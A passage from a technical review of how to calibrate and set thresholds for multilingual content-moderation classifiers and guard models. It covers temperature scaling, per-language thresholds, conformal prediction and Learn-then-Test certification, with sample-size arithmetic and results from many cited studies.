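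Temperature scaling with XSTest did little for prompts, partly because XSTest is an unusual set, full of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Liu and colleagues therefore fitted new temperatures on 100 examples, a smaller sample than XSTest, from the same collection as one of the tests. For Llama Guard 3, the XSTest temperature had lowered the ECE on that test's prompts only from 20.5% to 20.4%, while the new one lowered it to 16.4%. On responses, the XSTest temperature had raised the ECE from 11.1% to 13.0%, while the new one lowered it to 8.6%.

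### Borrowing a temperature from English

Labelled English text is cheap, so a team may hope to fit a temperature on English and use it for every language. Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*. They trained XLM-RoBERTa and multilingual BERT on English tasks, then compared a temperature fitted on English with one fitted on each target language. The figures are ECEs averaged over the languages other than English.

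| Task and model | Uncorrected | English temperature | Each language's own temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, XLM-RoBERTa | 13.3% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Inference, multilingual BERT | 12.3% | 6.3% | 4.8% |
| Commonsense, XLM-RoBERTa | 20.1% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Commonsense, multilingual BERT | 23.5% | 20.0% | 20.1% |

On the inference task, the English temperature removed about half the error, and using labels in the target language removed a little more. On the commonsense task, which had only 100 examples per language, those labels made no difference. Šuppa and Kopčan list this study among several that found English temperatures transfer poorly, which seems too harsh for the inference task, where most of the benefit carried over.

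For the commonsense task, label smoothing worked far better than either temperature. It trains a model towards slightly softened labels, so that the model never learns to be completely certain. This cut XLM-RoBERTa's ECE from 20.1% to 5.5%, and adding the English temperature cut it to 4.5%. Ahuja and colleagues advise teams with very little data in a language to combine label smoothing with a temperature fitted on that data. The temperature is a single number, so it is harder to overfit than all of a model's weights.

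Another option is to fit the temperature on a mixed set of languages. Yang, Dan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*, tested this on models that answer questions about a passage. For multilingual BERT, the average ECE over 12 languages was 16.4%. A temperature fitted on 10,600 English examples lowered it to 6.3%, and one fitted on about 3,000 examples in seven languages lowered it to 5.9%. The mixed temperature also improved calibration in languages missing from the set, but it raised the ECE in English from 6.8% to 7.9%.

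In current decision models, a temperature fitted on English can also worsen calibration in other languages. Du and colleagues fitted temperatures for their 25 models on 500 English items and on different numbers of items from each of the 13 other languages. The table shows the average ECE in those 13 languages, grouped by the language model each decision model is built on. The "all" row includes two ensembles.

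| Base model | Uncorrected | English temperature | 50 items from the language | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 models | 4.1% | 3.8% | 4.1% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 4 (13 models) | 4.0% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3.8 (8 models) | 4.6% | 3.1% | 3.7% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3.5 (2 models) | 4.8% | 13.6% | 9.7% | 9.3% | 8.9% |

Recalibrating with 500 labelled items per language reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.1% to 2.9%, but using 50 items didn't reduce it at all. The temperature fitted on English overcorrected the scores in other languages, taking the models from 2.7 points over-confident to 2.1 points under-confident. The two Qwen3.5 models could account for up to half of that under-confidence. For the 21 models built on Gemma 4 or Qwen3.8, the English temperature worked about as well as recalibrating with 100 labelled items from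 the target language, so it is a reasonable start for a team with no labels in that language.

For the Qwen3.5 models, even a temperature fitted on the target language nearly doubled the ECE compared with a temperature of 1, which leaves the scores unchanged. The likely reason is that fitting minimises log loss, not ECE. One wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9999 adds as much log loss as 87 correct answers with a confidence of 0.90. A few such errors can raise the temperature so much that the confidence scores for the many correct answers become far too low. A team should therefore compare the ECE before and after recalibration on texts it didn't use for fitting, and keep the original scores if the ECE rises.

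All three multilingual studies measure confidence in the top answer, mostly on tasks other than safety. This makes them good evidence about confidence thresholds but weak evidence about blocking, where it matters more how often a language needs an offset. Aziz and colleagues come closest to measuring this. Refitting only the threshold often improved their results, which suggests that many languages need an offset.

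### Scores with nothing left to adjust

Every correction described above needs scores that vary. The reasoning guard that Na tested barely meets that condition because 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false positive rate.

Tied scores can cause such a loss. Suppose a guard gives a score of 1 to 90% of harmful texts and 8% of harmless ones, and 0 to all the others. To cut the false positive rate from 8% to 1%, a platform has to drop seven eighths of the flags. Since all the flagged texts have the same score, it can only choose among them at random, and recall falls from 90% to 11%. Recalibrating with a temperature, an offset or a rising curve wouldn't break the ties, because texts with equal scores would all get the same new score.

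Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, computes its score in one step, without written reasoning, and its logits stay between −10 and 10. Its scores spread over the whole range. Rescaling them with a single temperature lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.3% to 1.5%, but Na didn't compare languages.

Rounding can have the same effect as saturation. Šuppa and Kopčan note that Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna return probabilities to two decimal places, and that services which round like this return exact zeros. A score of 1.00 then stands for every logit above 5.3. If the right correction for a language is to subtract 4 from the logit, a text with a logit of 5.3 should end up at 0.79 and one with a logit of 9 at 0.99, but both have a rounded score of 1.00 and can't be told apart. A team that plans to recalibrate should ask the provider for unrounded scores or logits.

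With a reasoning guard, a team could run it several times on each text and use the share of "harmful" verdicts as the score. In Na's tests, this would have separated few texts, because two runs on the same text disagreed only 2.5% of the time. A more promising option is to use the guard's internal vectors. Na fitted a simple linear score to the vector at the point where the guard gives its verdict, and it reached an AUROC of 0.91 on text. Such a score can take intermediate values, so a team can apply a threshold or an offset to it, but they need access to the model's weights and labelled examples to train what is in effect a second classifier.

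## How many labelled examples does a per-language threshold need?

The number depends on how strong a guarantee the team needs. One or two labelled examples of each class can improve a badly placed threshold. With 100 to 200 examples, a team can meet a target on average, but the particular threshold it sets may miss by several percentage points. To be confident that a particular threshold stays within its limit, the team needs about 300 harmless texts for a 1% false positive rate, or several hundred labelled items for a 5% error rate among the answers the system handles on its own.

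### Holding a false positive rate

A team that wants to limit false alarms needs only harmless texts. It scores a sample of them in the language $L$ and takes a quantile. For a limit of 1%, the threshold is the score that 99% of them don't exceed:

$$\tau_L = Q_{0.99}\{\,s(x) : x \text{ is a harmless text in } L\,\}$$

Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*, used this method on detectors of watermarks, which are hidden statistical marks in AI-generated text. They required at least 200 unmarked texts per language for a 1% limit and 100 for a 5% limit. For one pairing of watermark and language model, a threshold set on pooled data from 11 languages caught no watermarked text in any of them, while separate thresholds caught 79.9% on average. This happened even though the AUROC averaged 0.986. Pooling can fail this way if unmarked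 text in one language gets very high scores. All the false alarms that the limit allows may then come from that language, which gives it a false-alarm rate of 11% and leaves the threshold far too high for the other ten.

A small sample can't confirm a low false positive rate. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no false alarm among $n$ harmless texts is $0.99^n$. For 100 texts this is 37%, so a clean result means little. It falls below 5% at 299 texts. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, give the general formula for a limit $\alpha$ and a confidence of $1-\delta$:

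$$n = \left\lceil \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)} \right\rceil$$

One false alarm raises the requirement from 299 texts to 473.

The table shows what a team can expect if it picks a score from its sample of harmless texts and flags every text that scores higher. The figures follow from the binomial distribution and assume that no two texts have the same score.

| Harmless texts | Threshold | Average false positive rate | Chance that the true rate is over 1% | Chance that it is over 1.5% |
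|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Highest score | 1.0% | 37% | 22% |
| 299 | Highest score | 0.3% | 5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10th highest score | 1.0% | 46% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 5th highest score | 0.5% | 3% | under 0.1% |

A threshold set for a false positive rate of exactly 1% will exceed that rate nearly half the time, even with 1,000 texts, but rarely by much. A team that wants to stay below 1% has to aim lower. It must aim for 0.3% with 299 texts but can aim for 0.5% with 1,000, which lets it catch more harmful text.

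Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, control the average. They compare the score of a new text with those of $n$ harmless ones and compute

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

The researchers act on a text if $p(x)$ is at most 0.01. With 1,000 harmless texts, the threshold is the 10th highest score. For a phishing and spam classifier, the false positive rate averaged 0.6% with either 100 or 1,000 harmless emails, but its standard deviation between samples was 0.6 percentage points with 100 emails and 0.2 with 1,000. They recommend using at least 1,000. Because they drew every sample from the same 2,000 emails, the larger samples overlapped, and the rate would vary somewhat more between independent samples.

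Estimating recall takes fewer labels in principle, but they are much harder to get. If a threshold flags all of 14 randomly chosen harmful texts, a team can be 95% confident that recall is above 80%, because at 80% recall the chance of flagging all 14 is only $0.8^{14}$, or 4.4%. At the rate of hateful tweets that Tonneau and colleagues found in Portuguese, a team would have to read about 13,000 random tweets to find 14. Labelling only posts the classifier has already flagged takes less work, but it overestimates recall.

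### Split conformal prediction

A system that can defer to people needs a different kind of threshold. Split conformal prediction sets one so that the correct label stays among the system's candidate labels for, say, 90% of texts. With 100 labelled texts, it works like this:

1. For each labelled text, take the probability that the model gave the correct label and subtract it from 1. A high result means that the model did badly.
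2. Sort the results and take the $k$-th smallest, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. With $n = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is $\lceil 90.9 \rceil = 91$. Call this result $q$.
3. For a new text, list every label with a probability of at least $1-q$. If $q$ is 0.62, the cut-off is 0.38.
4. If the list has exactly one label, act on it. Otherwise, defer to a person.

If the new text comes from the same source as the 100 labelled ones, its result is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined order. The list contains the correct label if the result falls in the first 91 places, which has a probability of 91/101, or 90.1%. This holds even if the model isn't calibrated. Papers on conformal prediction call the share of lists with the correct label "coverage", but "inclusion rate" is clearer because "coverage" could be confused with the share of texts that the system handles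 alone.

The guarantee holds on average over the texts the team labelled. If the team pools its languages, some may fall far below 90% while others exceed it. For a per-language guarantee, the team repeats the four steps separately on each language's texts, which gives each language its own $q$.

When harm is rare, a moderation system can meet the target by labelling everything harmless. A team that wants to limit both misses and false alarms therefore has to fit $q$ separately on harmful and harmless texts, and needs enough labelled examples of each.

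### What separate thresholds cost in Somali

In *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (September 2026), Vangala and Vangala compared pooled and per-language thresholds for classifying news topics in 16 African languages and tweet sentiment in 12. Their simple classifier used words and short strings of letters, and trained in minutes on one processor core. They repeated each test on 30 random splits of the data.

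On news, the pooled threshold had an overall inclusion rate of 90.2%, against a target of 90%, but the rate varied widely between languages. Separate thresholds brought every language's rate to between 89.1% and 91.0%.

| News in | Inclusion rate, pooled threshold | Deferred, own threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Somali | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Tigrinya | 83.7% | 26.4% |
| Swahili | 86.8% | 16.5% |
| chiShona | 93.8% | under 5% |
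| Nigerian Pidgin | 96.4% | under 8% |

With the pooled threshold, the system deferred only 9.5% of Somali articles to people, and 79.5% of the labels it assigned alone were correct. With a Somali threshold, 94.4% were correct, but people had to read more than four times as many articles. Across all 16 languages, the share of articles deferred rose only from 6.6% to 10.1%. For tweets, the share fell slightly, from 59.4% to 58.4%, because decreases in some languages outweighed increases in others, but the system still sent about 85% of Amharic and Xitsonga tweets to people.

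The separate Somali threshold is stricter than necessary if the aim is only to limit wrong automatic labels to 10% of all articles. The pooled threshold gave about 19% of Somali articles a wrong automatic label, and the separate threshold reduced this to about 3%. The rate is well below 10% because the method also counts a list of several labels as a failure if it omits the correct one, even though a person then reads the article. A team that cares only about wrong automatic labels could limit those directly and defer fewer Somali articles.

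Vangala and Vangala conclude that 100 to 200 labels per language are enough. With only 20 labels, the inclusion rate averaged 90.4%, but its standard deviation across splits was 6 points, compared with about 3 points with 100 labels and 2 points with 200. These figures closely match theory, which also implies that the inclusion rate will be below 90% for 45% of samples of 100 labels, and below 85% for about 5% of them. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets (2025)* shows the same problem on synthetic data. Results vary so much more with 100 examples than with 1,000 that the average guarantee is a poor guide to how a single deployment will perform.

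When Yao and colleagues applied the method to gpt-6-luna's answers to voice-assistant requests, separate thresholds again brought every language's inclusion rate to its target. But the share of requests the system handled alone became more unequal, with the gap between English and the lowest language widening from 30 to 51 percentage points. This was partly due to rounding. In 42 of the 51 languages, the fitted threshold included every option with a probability of at least 0.01, so the system could act alone only if all the other options had rounded to zero.

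### Certifying a threshold with Learn-then-Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, developed a method that gives a guarantee about the particular threshold a team ends up with. The team picks an error limit, such as 5% of the answers handled alone, and a confidence, such as 90%. It writes down a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the labels. For each candidate, it assumes that the true error rate is above the limit and computes how likely so few errors would be if the rate were exactly at the limit. If $n$ labelled items clear the threshold and $e$ of them are wrong, that probability is

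$$p = \sum_{i=0}^{e} \binom{n}{i}\, 0.05^{\,i}\, 0.95^{\,n-i}$$

A small $p$ is evidence that the error rate is below 5%. A team that tests only one threshold at 90% confidence needs $p$ to be at most 0.1. With 200 handled items, a threshold passes with five errors ($p = 0.062$) but fails with six ($p = 0.124$), even though six errors is an observed error rate of only 3%.

The smallest sample that can pass has no errors. Then $p = 0.95^n$, and

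$$0.95^n \le 0.1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln 0.95} = 44.9$$

so a team needs 45 error-free items. With one error it needs 77, and with two it needs 105.

Testing 50 thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the permitted probability of accepting a bad threshold, 0.1, by 50, giving 0.002 per test. This raises the requirement to 122 error-free items, since $\ln 0.002 / \ln 0.95 = 121.2$.

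Fixed-sequence testing keeps the minimum at 45 because the team can test each threshold at the full 0.1 level. The team starts with the strictest threshold and stops at the first failure. It can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most 10%. However, the strictest threshold may accept too few items to pass, and then the team never tests the others.

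These minimums count only the labelled items that the system would handle. If a threshold accepts 30% of requests in a language, a team needs about 150 labels to get 45 that clear it. Languages in which a model is less confident therefore need more labels for the same guarantee.

### Certificates from 83 to 500 labels

Yao and colleagues first tried both procedures on gpt-6-luna with 83 labels per language, testing 50 thresholds from 0.50 to 0.99. Neither procedure certified a threshold in any of 51 languages, so a system that followed the result would have deferred every request. The Bonferroni version needed 122 handled items, more than the whole sample. The fixed sequence needed 45 at a threshold of 0.99, where no language had more than 26.

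They then repeated the fixed-sequence test on a larger set of requests and three commercial interfaces, with 200 random splits per language. The middle columns give the share of trials in which the test certified a threshold. The last column gives the range across the three interfaces for thresholds that simply kept errors to 5% on the labelled sample.

| Labels per language | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider | Uncertified thresholds that exceeded 5% errors |
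|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0% | 0.2% | 4% | 54–62% |
| 150 | 2% | 30% | 27% | 53–59% |
| 300 | 11% | 63% | 55% | 50–53% |
| 500 | 18% | 87% | 78% | 49–53% |

More labels made certificates much more common but hardly changed how often the uncertified thresholds exceeded the limit. Those thresholds are set to target 5%, so about half exceed it at any sample size, and extra labels only bring them closer to it.

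Certification results also varied by language. With 500 labels, Perplexity Decider obtained a certificate for English in every trial but for Khmer in only 12% of trials. If trials without a certificate count as 0%, its certified thresholds let it handle 78% of English requests and an average of 46% of requests in the other languages.

The starting threshold also mattered. When Yao and colleagues added 1.00 to the list, the Microsoft and Perplexity interfaces got no certificates. Neither interface ever returned a probability of 1.00, so the first test had no items and the procedure stopped. A team should therefore start from a threshold that it expects at least 45 items to reach, and choose it without using the labels reserved for the test.

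Messoudi and Mansar applied the fixed-sequence test to English data, including two moderation sets and one on prompt injection (text that tries to hijack an AI system). They set limits on the share of harmful texts among those a classifier lets through. Across models, datasets and limits, the share exceeded its limit on new data in 42% of cases when they took the scores at face value, 51.7% when they picked the threshold that looked best on labelled data, and 7.8% when they used certified thresholds. At a limit of 5%, though, they could certify a threshold for only 10 of 47 model-dataset combinations.

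Certified thresholds also blocked more harmless text. On one moderation set, the limit was that at most 15% of the prompts let through could be harmful. Taking Qwen3Guard's scores at face value let through 93% of harmless prompts, but 38% of all the prompts let through were harmful. A certified threshold reduced that share to 11.5%, but let through only 61% of harmless prompts.

Limits like these suit test sets in which about half the texts are harmful. Where only 2.5% of comments are toxic, a limit of 0.5% might be more useful. To certify that limit at 90% confidence, a team would need 460 comments that the classifier let through, none of them toxic.

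### Why recommendations range from two labels to a thousand

The recommended numbers differ mainly because the studies ask for different things.

| Study | Labels per language | What they achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues | 1 or 2 of each class | Higher F1 on average |
| Vangala and Vangala | 100 to 200 | Correct label listed for 90% of texts, on average |
| Du and colleagues | A few hundred | 95% accuracy among accepted answers, on average |
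| Yao and colleagues | 300 to 500 | A certified 5% error limit in most trials, on two of three interfaces |
| Bista and colleagues | At least 1,000, all harmless | 1% false positive rate, with little variation between samples |

A few labels can raise F1 because even a rough correction improves a badly placed threshold, and F1 changes slowly near its best threshold. Setting a threshold for a 1% false positive rate takes far more labels, because it depends on the few harmless texts with the highest scores, and a sample of 20 may contain none like them.

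Du and colleagues needed fewer labels than a certificate requires because their results are averages. Thresholds fitted on 50 items per language gave 93.7% accuracy on new questions, against a target of 95%. Accuracy was 94.7% with 200 items and 94.9% with 500. For an operator who covers many languages and cares about the overall error rate, 200 labels per language are nearly as good as 500. But a good average doesn't help speakers of a language whose threshold happened to come out too low.

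Retraining a classifier takes even more labels. *Does System One Transfer?* compares the decision model Jev, used without training examples, with classifiers trained on each of ten regional languages of Indonesia. In nine of the ten languages, the trained classifiers needed more than 500 labels to match Jev. A team with 200 labels would usually do better fitting a threshold for an existing model than training a new one.

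### Languages without labels

Vangala and Vangala also tested their sentiment classifier on tweets in Oromo and Tigrinya, for which it had no training data. With the threshold from the other 12 languages, the system labelled 9.3% of Oromo tweets and 16.8% of Tigrinya tweets on its own. Of those labels, 33.8% and 37.6% were correct, about the same as guessing among three options. With thresholds fitted on a few hundred tweets in each language, the system restored the inclusion rate to 90% by deferring 96.8% of Oromo tweets and 95.0% of Tigrinya tweets.

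The overall error limit would have hidden much of this failure. The system deferred most Oromo tweets, so only about 6% of all Oromo tweets got a wrong automatic label, which is within the 10% limit. Checking just 30 of the tweets it labelled automatically would have been enough to reveal the problem.

Those few hundred labels showed that the classifier wasn't useful in Oromo, but they didn't fix the problem. Until a team has such labels for a new language, the safe choice for a system that can defer is to send everything in that language to human reviewers.

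A team can limit a blocking system's false positives without labels by setting the threshold to flag, for example, 1% of a random sample of texts in the language. The false positive rate is highest if every flagged text is harmless, and it is then $1\%/(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is prevalence, or 1.05% if 5% of texts are harmful. Because of sampling error, the team needs at least 299 texts to be 95% sure that the threshold flags no more than 1% of all texts in the language. This method doesn't measure recall, which would be only about 1% if the classifier's scores in the language were random.

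### Labels from the wrong texts

All these guarantees assume that the labelled texts come from the same source as the texts the system will handle. Vangala and Vangala tested this assumption using the tweets' official development and test sets. Separate thresholds fitted on the development tweets had an inclusion rate of only 79.8% on the test tweets in Moroccan Arabic, and 84.8% in both Algerian Arabic and Nigerian Pidgin. When they mixed the two sets and split them at random, the rate returned to 90% in all three languages. The shortfall came from differences between the development and test tweets, so more development tweets would not have fixed it.

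False positive limits can fail for the same reason. Bista and colleagues set a threshold for a 1% false positive rate on harmless emails from the company Enron. On harmless emails from another collection, SpamAssassin, the rate was 2.1% because the classifier gave high scores to more of them.

Translated English texts are also a risky substitute for local texts, because Du and colleagues' models did better on translations by a language model than on translations by people.

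Near-duplicates, such as fifty versions of one insult or fifty comments copied from the same template, give a team little more information than a single example. *ThinkJev (2026)*, which applies Learn-then-Test to a decision model, therefore counts each group of related examples as one. By that rule, a team that translates 100 texts into 50 languages and pools the results has 100 independent examples, not 5,000.

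Labels can also go out of date. Bista and colleagues advise collecting new harmless texts and refitting the threshold after every change to the model or its prompt. At 299 texts per language, a service in 50 languages would need about 15,000 new texts for each update.

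## Can translation or multilingual training make one threshold work?

A team that wants to keep one threshold for every language can translate every text into English before classifying it, or train the classifier on many languages until equally harmful texts get equal scores. Both methods bring other languages closer to English, but neither has made a shared threshold equally reliable everywhere. Translation nearly closed one gap between languages in three commercial decision models but left another open. Training on 46 languages gave a guard model similar error rates in most of the languages tested, but the model still flagged more than half of harmless prompts in Hindi and Thai.

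### Translating requests into English

Yao and colleagues had a small language model, gpt-5.4-mini, translate the 50,000 non-English voice-assistant requests from their main test into English. They sent the translations to the same three interfaces and kept the confidence threshold at 0.9. Each cell gives the result before and after translation.

| | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
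|---|---|---|---|
| English lead at 0.9 on requests right in both languages, points | 11.2, 0.8 | 11.7, 1.0 | 8.6, 1.4 |
| Swahili coverage at 0.9 | 36%, 58% | 41%, 72% | 48%, 76% |
| Errors among accepted Swahili answers | 5.8%, 7.1% | 5.2%, 4.8% | 4.0%, 6.1% |
| English lead in coverage at a 5% error target, points | 17.3, 13.7 | 18.0, 6.7 | 18.9, 10.8 |

At a threshold of 0.9, translation almost removed the English lead. On Perplexity Decider, it also raised the number of wrong answers accepted in Swahili from 19 to 46 out of 1,000 requests, and the number of right answers accepted from 461 to 714.

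The last row compares languages at the same error rate, with a separate threshold for each, and English kept a clear lead in coverage. Translation raised the average coverage of the other languages by 11 points on Microsoft-Decision-1 and 8 on Perplexity Decider. On gpt-6-luna, the rise was under 4 points and could be due to chance. English probably kept its lead partly because translation can hide uncertainty. If a translator turns a request to cancel an alarm into a fluent English request to set one, the text given to the decision model shows no sign of the error. The translator also matters. Khmer had the lowest coverage after translation on all three interfaces, between 45% and 60%, and Yao and colleagues tried only one translator.

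Their requests were first written in English, so translating them back might recover the originals. About 18% of the translations matched the original wording, apart from capitals and punctuation. But the gap shrank almost as much without those matches, and also in the half of the translations least similar to the originals. Requests that native speakers wrote in five African languages are better evidence. Machine translation into English raised Microsoft-Decision-1's accuracy on them from 70% to 92% and its coverage from 43% to 81%.

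A team could instead translate the question and option descriptions into the user's language. In a smaller test, this widened the English lead on gpt-6-luna from 8 to 18 points. Japanese coverage fell from 56% to 27%, though accuracy stayed at 84%. Results on the other two interfaces changed little. A guard model that reads its safety rules in the prompt may therefore need a separate test for each language the rules are written in.

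### What translation loses in toxic text

Translation probably preserves a request to play music better than it preserves an insult. Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Translate, then Detect* that slurs and taboos often have no equivalent in another language, and that abusive posts often mix languages or disguise words with odd spellings. For example, a translator could easily miss the vulgar Hokkien word from the Taiwanese test by reading its characters for meaning instead of sound.

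Translation can also lose tone. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that language models tended to write clean, formal prose when translating its English training data into other languages. Terse messages became polished sentences, and slang became neutral wording. The developers therefore had the translator name each text's tone first and then keep to it. A second model checked that each harmful request still asked for the same thing. In a trial on Amharic, that check rejected 29 of 30 translations, although a manual review found them accurate, so the developers switched it off for Amharic and other African languages where it was unreliable. A moderation system translates in the opposite direction, into English, but its translations could lose tone in the same way.

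Lowering the threshold catches few of the harmful texts that translation makes sound harmless. The made-up English classifier from earlier has 84% recall and a 2.3% false positive rate at a logit threshold of 2. If translation makes a fifth of harmful texts sound like harmless ones, recall falls to 68%. Lowering the threshold to 1 raises recall only to 81% and increases the false positive rate to 16%.

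Some models refuse to translate toxic text. Bell and colleagues saw this with Llama 3.1 8B, most often in Thai. A classifier that receives a polite refusal instead of a translation will probably give it a low toxicity score and let the original message through. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary translation data, it refused less in every language. Annotators checked a sample of the apparent refusals in five languages and found that the fine-tuned model had translated all of those texts.

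HaloGuard's developers met the same problem when their English keyword filter missed a Swahili refusal, which entered the training data as a harmless text. They replaced the filter with one that compares embeddings and discards any output whose cosine similarity to any of 16 stock refusals exceeds 0.72. Refusals in different languages scored between 0.85 and 0.95, and genuine translations scored between 0.40 and 0.61. A single threshold works here because the two groups' scores are so far apart, which is rarely true of harmful and harmless texts.

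Translation also adds cost and delay to every message, because a translator has to generate the whole text while a guard model needs to produce only a short label. The smallest translator that Bell and colleagues tested has 3.3 billion parameters, about four times as many as the smaller HaloGuard model.

### When translating first gives a better ranking

Bell and colleagues tested toxicity classifiers on human-written texts in 17 languages. For each language, they compared the AUROC of the best classifier for the original text with that of the best combination of a translator and a classifier that supports English. A minority of the classifiers for original text had been trained on data from the same source as the test.

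| Language | Original text, classifier trained on other data | Original text, classifier trained on matching data | English translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | none | 0.85 |
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| German | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Arabic | 0.92 | none | 0.89 |
| Thai | 0.57 | none | 0.67 |
| Malayalam | 0.38 | none | 0.45 |

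Translating first beat classifiers trained on other data in 13 of 16 languages, and classifiers trained on matching data in three of seven. Four of the 13 wins mean little, because in Malayalam, Kannada, Tamil and Telugu both methods scored below 0.5, which means they ranked harmless texts above toxic ones more often than not. All four languages come from one collection of comments, as does Hindi, where both methods also scored below 0.5, so there may be a problem with the collection's labels. Rankings in Hebrew, which came from another source, were also no better than chance. In the ten languages where rankings were better than chance, translation won in all but Arabic.

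The comparison is also slightly biased towards translation, because Bell and colleagues picked the best combinations using the test results and had several translators to choose from. When they used the same multilingual classifier on translated and original text, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages, though they again chose the best translator for each language.

When each method used one fixed classifier, translation helped more in languages with more web text and better translations. It therefore tends to help least in low-resource languages, where a team is also least likely to find a good local classifier. Amharic is an exception. It has the least web text of the 17 languages, but classifying its translations gave an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.88 for a classifier trained on matching Amharic data.

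When Llama 3.1 8B judged toxicity itself, however, translating the text first made it more accurate in six of the seven languages with the least web text, but gave only a narrow advantage across all 17. Translation may therefore be worth trying for a guard built on a similar language model, even in a low-resource language.

The AUROCs don't show whether an English threshold works on translations. Ukrainian translations could have an AUROC of 0.85 and still score lower than equally toxic English comments if the translator softened them all a little. None of the classifiers was trained on translated text. A team that translates everything still needs labelled texts from each language to check its error rates at the threshold.

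### A guard that took Chinese script for harm

The alternative is to train the classifier on many languages. HaloGuard's developers first translated only the harmful half of their English training data. The classifier learned to treat text in a non-Latin script as probably harmful, and it rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

This follows from how a classifier learns. If language $L$ is more common among harmful training texts than among harmless ones, the language itself becomes evidence of harm. By Bayes' rule, it adds this amount to the logit:

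$$\ln\frac{P(L \mid \text{harmful})}{P(L \mid \text{harmless})}$$

If all the Chinese texts are harmful, the denominator is zero and the term has no upper limit. The term is zero when Chinese makes up the same share of both classes, so the classifier has to rely on the text's content.

The developers therefore added harmless texts in every language. For each type of harm, they wrote pairs of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, on the same subject and with much of the same vocabulary. For example, they paired advice on using accelerants for arson with questions about how investigators detect accelerants after a fire. They translated each pair into every language and kept all versions of it together, in either the training data or the test data, so that test scores couldn't be inflated by pairs the classifier had seen in training.

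Too many harmless translations also made the guard catch fewer harmful prompts in English, as happened with an early mixture in which they made up 65.6% of the data. The developers then limited each language to eight examples for each narrow type of harm and protected the English data from cuts. In the final mixture, harmless translations make up 44.7% of the data, harmful translations 18.0% and English texts 37.3%.

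The classes are still not balanced across languages. Harmful texts make up 45% of the English data but only 25% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data. A classifier that followed these proportions would subtract about 0.9 from the logit of a text in one of those three languages, relative to English. If the language still biases the scores, the training mixture should now push scores in those three languages towards "safe".

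### Why Hindi and Thai still fail

The table shows results for the larger HaloGuard model, which has 4 billion parameters. The last two columns give $d'$, calculated from the error rates as before.

| Language group | Harmful share of training data | False positive rate | Missed | $d'$ | $d'$, smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.4% | 16.1% | 0.3% | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| European and Semitic | 26.7% | 12.7% | 1.3% | 3.4 | 3.3 |
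| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 25.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Arabic-script | 27.7% | 17.8% | 2.6% | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Indic | 28.7% | 60.7% | 9.3% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Southeast Asian | 30.1% | 52.6% | 12.0% | 1.1 | 1.0 |

On the same test, the false positive rate is 16.1% for English and less than 2 points higher for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic-script texts, so the script shortcut seems to be largely gone in those languages. The developers call their fix only partial because false positives in every group are far above the English rate of 2.4%, but that rate comes from a different set of tests. One threshold gives these languages roughly the English false positive rate, though it misses several times as many harmful prompts.

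The averages in the report are consistent with a test in which Hindi is the only Indic language and Thai the only Southeast Asian one. If so, the poor results in those rows come from the guard's trouble separating harmful from harmless prompts within each language, not from pooling languages that need different thresholds. A larger model didn't help much. In Hindi, its false positive rate was 8 points lower than the smaller model's, but its miss rate was 3.5 points higher, about the same effect as raising the threshold.

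The developers say these two groups do worse because they have the smallest shares of harmful training data, but by the developers' own figures, the three other non-English groups have even smaller shares. A shortage of harmful examples would also be an odd reason for a guard to flag too much. The underlying language models are another possible cause. HaloGuard is built on small Qwen3.5 models, and Du and colleagues found that a larger Qwen3.5 model did much worse in Thai and Tamil than in English.

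The translated data lacked some kinds of text. The developers told the translator to write Hindi in Devanagari script and never in the Latin letters that people often use to type it online. Each translation also stays in one language, so the guard was trained on few prompts that mix Hindi and English or Tagalog and English.

### How much do a few thousand examples in the language help?

Du and colleagues ran 81 controlled fine-tuning experiments to test whether more or different training data would close the accuracy gap between languages. They started from three general language models and usually trained each on 24,000 examples of decision tasks, varying the languages, tasks or training method. The table shows how many points lower accuracy was in Tamil than in English on matching questions.

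| Base model | Before training | English examples only | 2,000 examples in Tamil | 8,000 examples in Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 | 21.4 | 19.6 | 13.9 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | 16.3 | 15.3 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Gemma 4 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |

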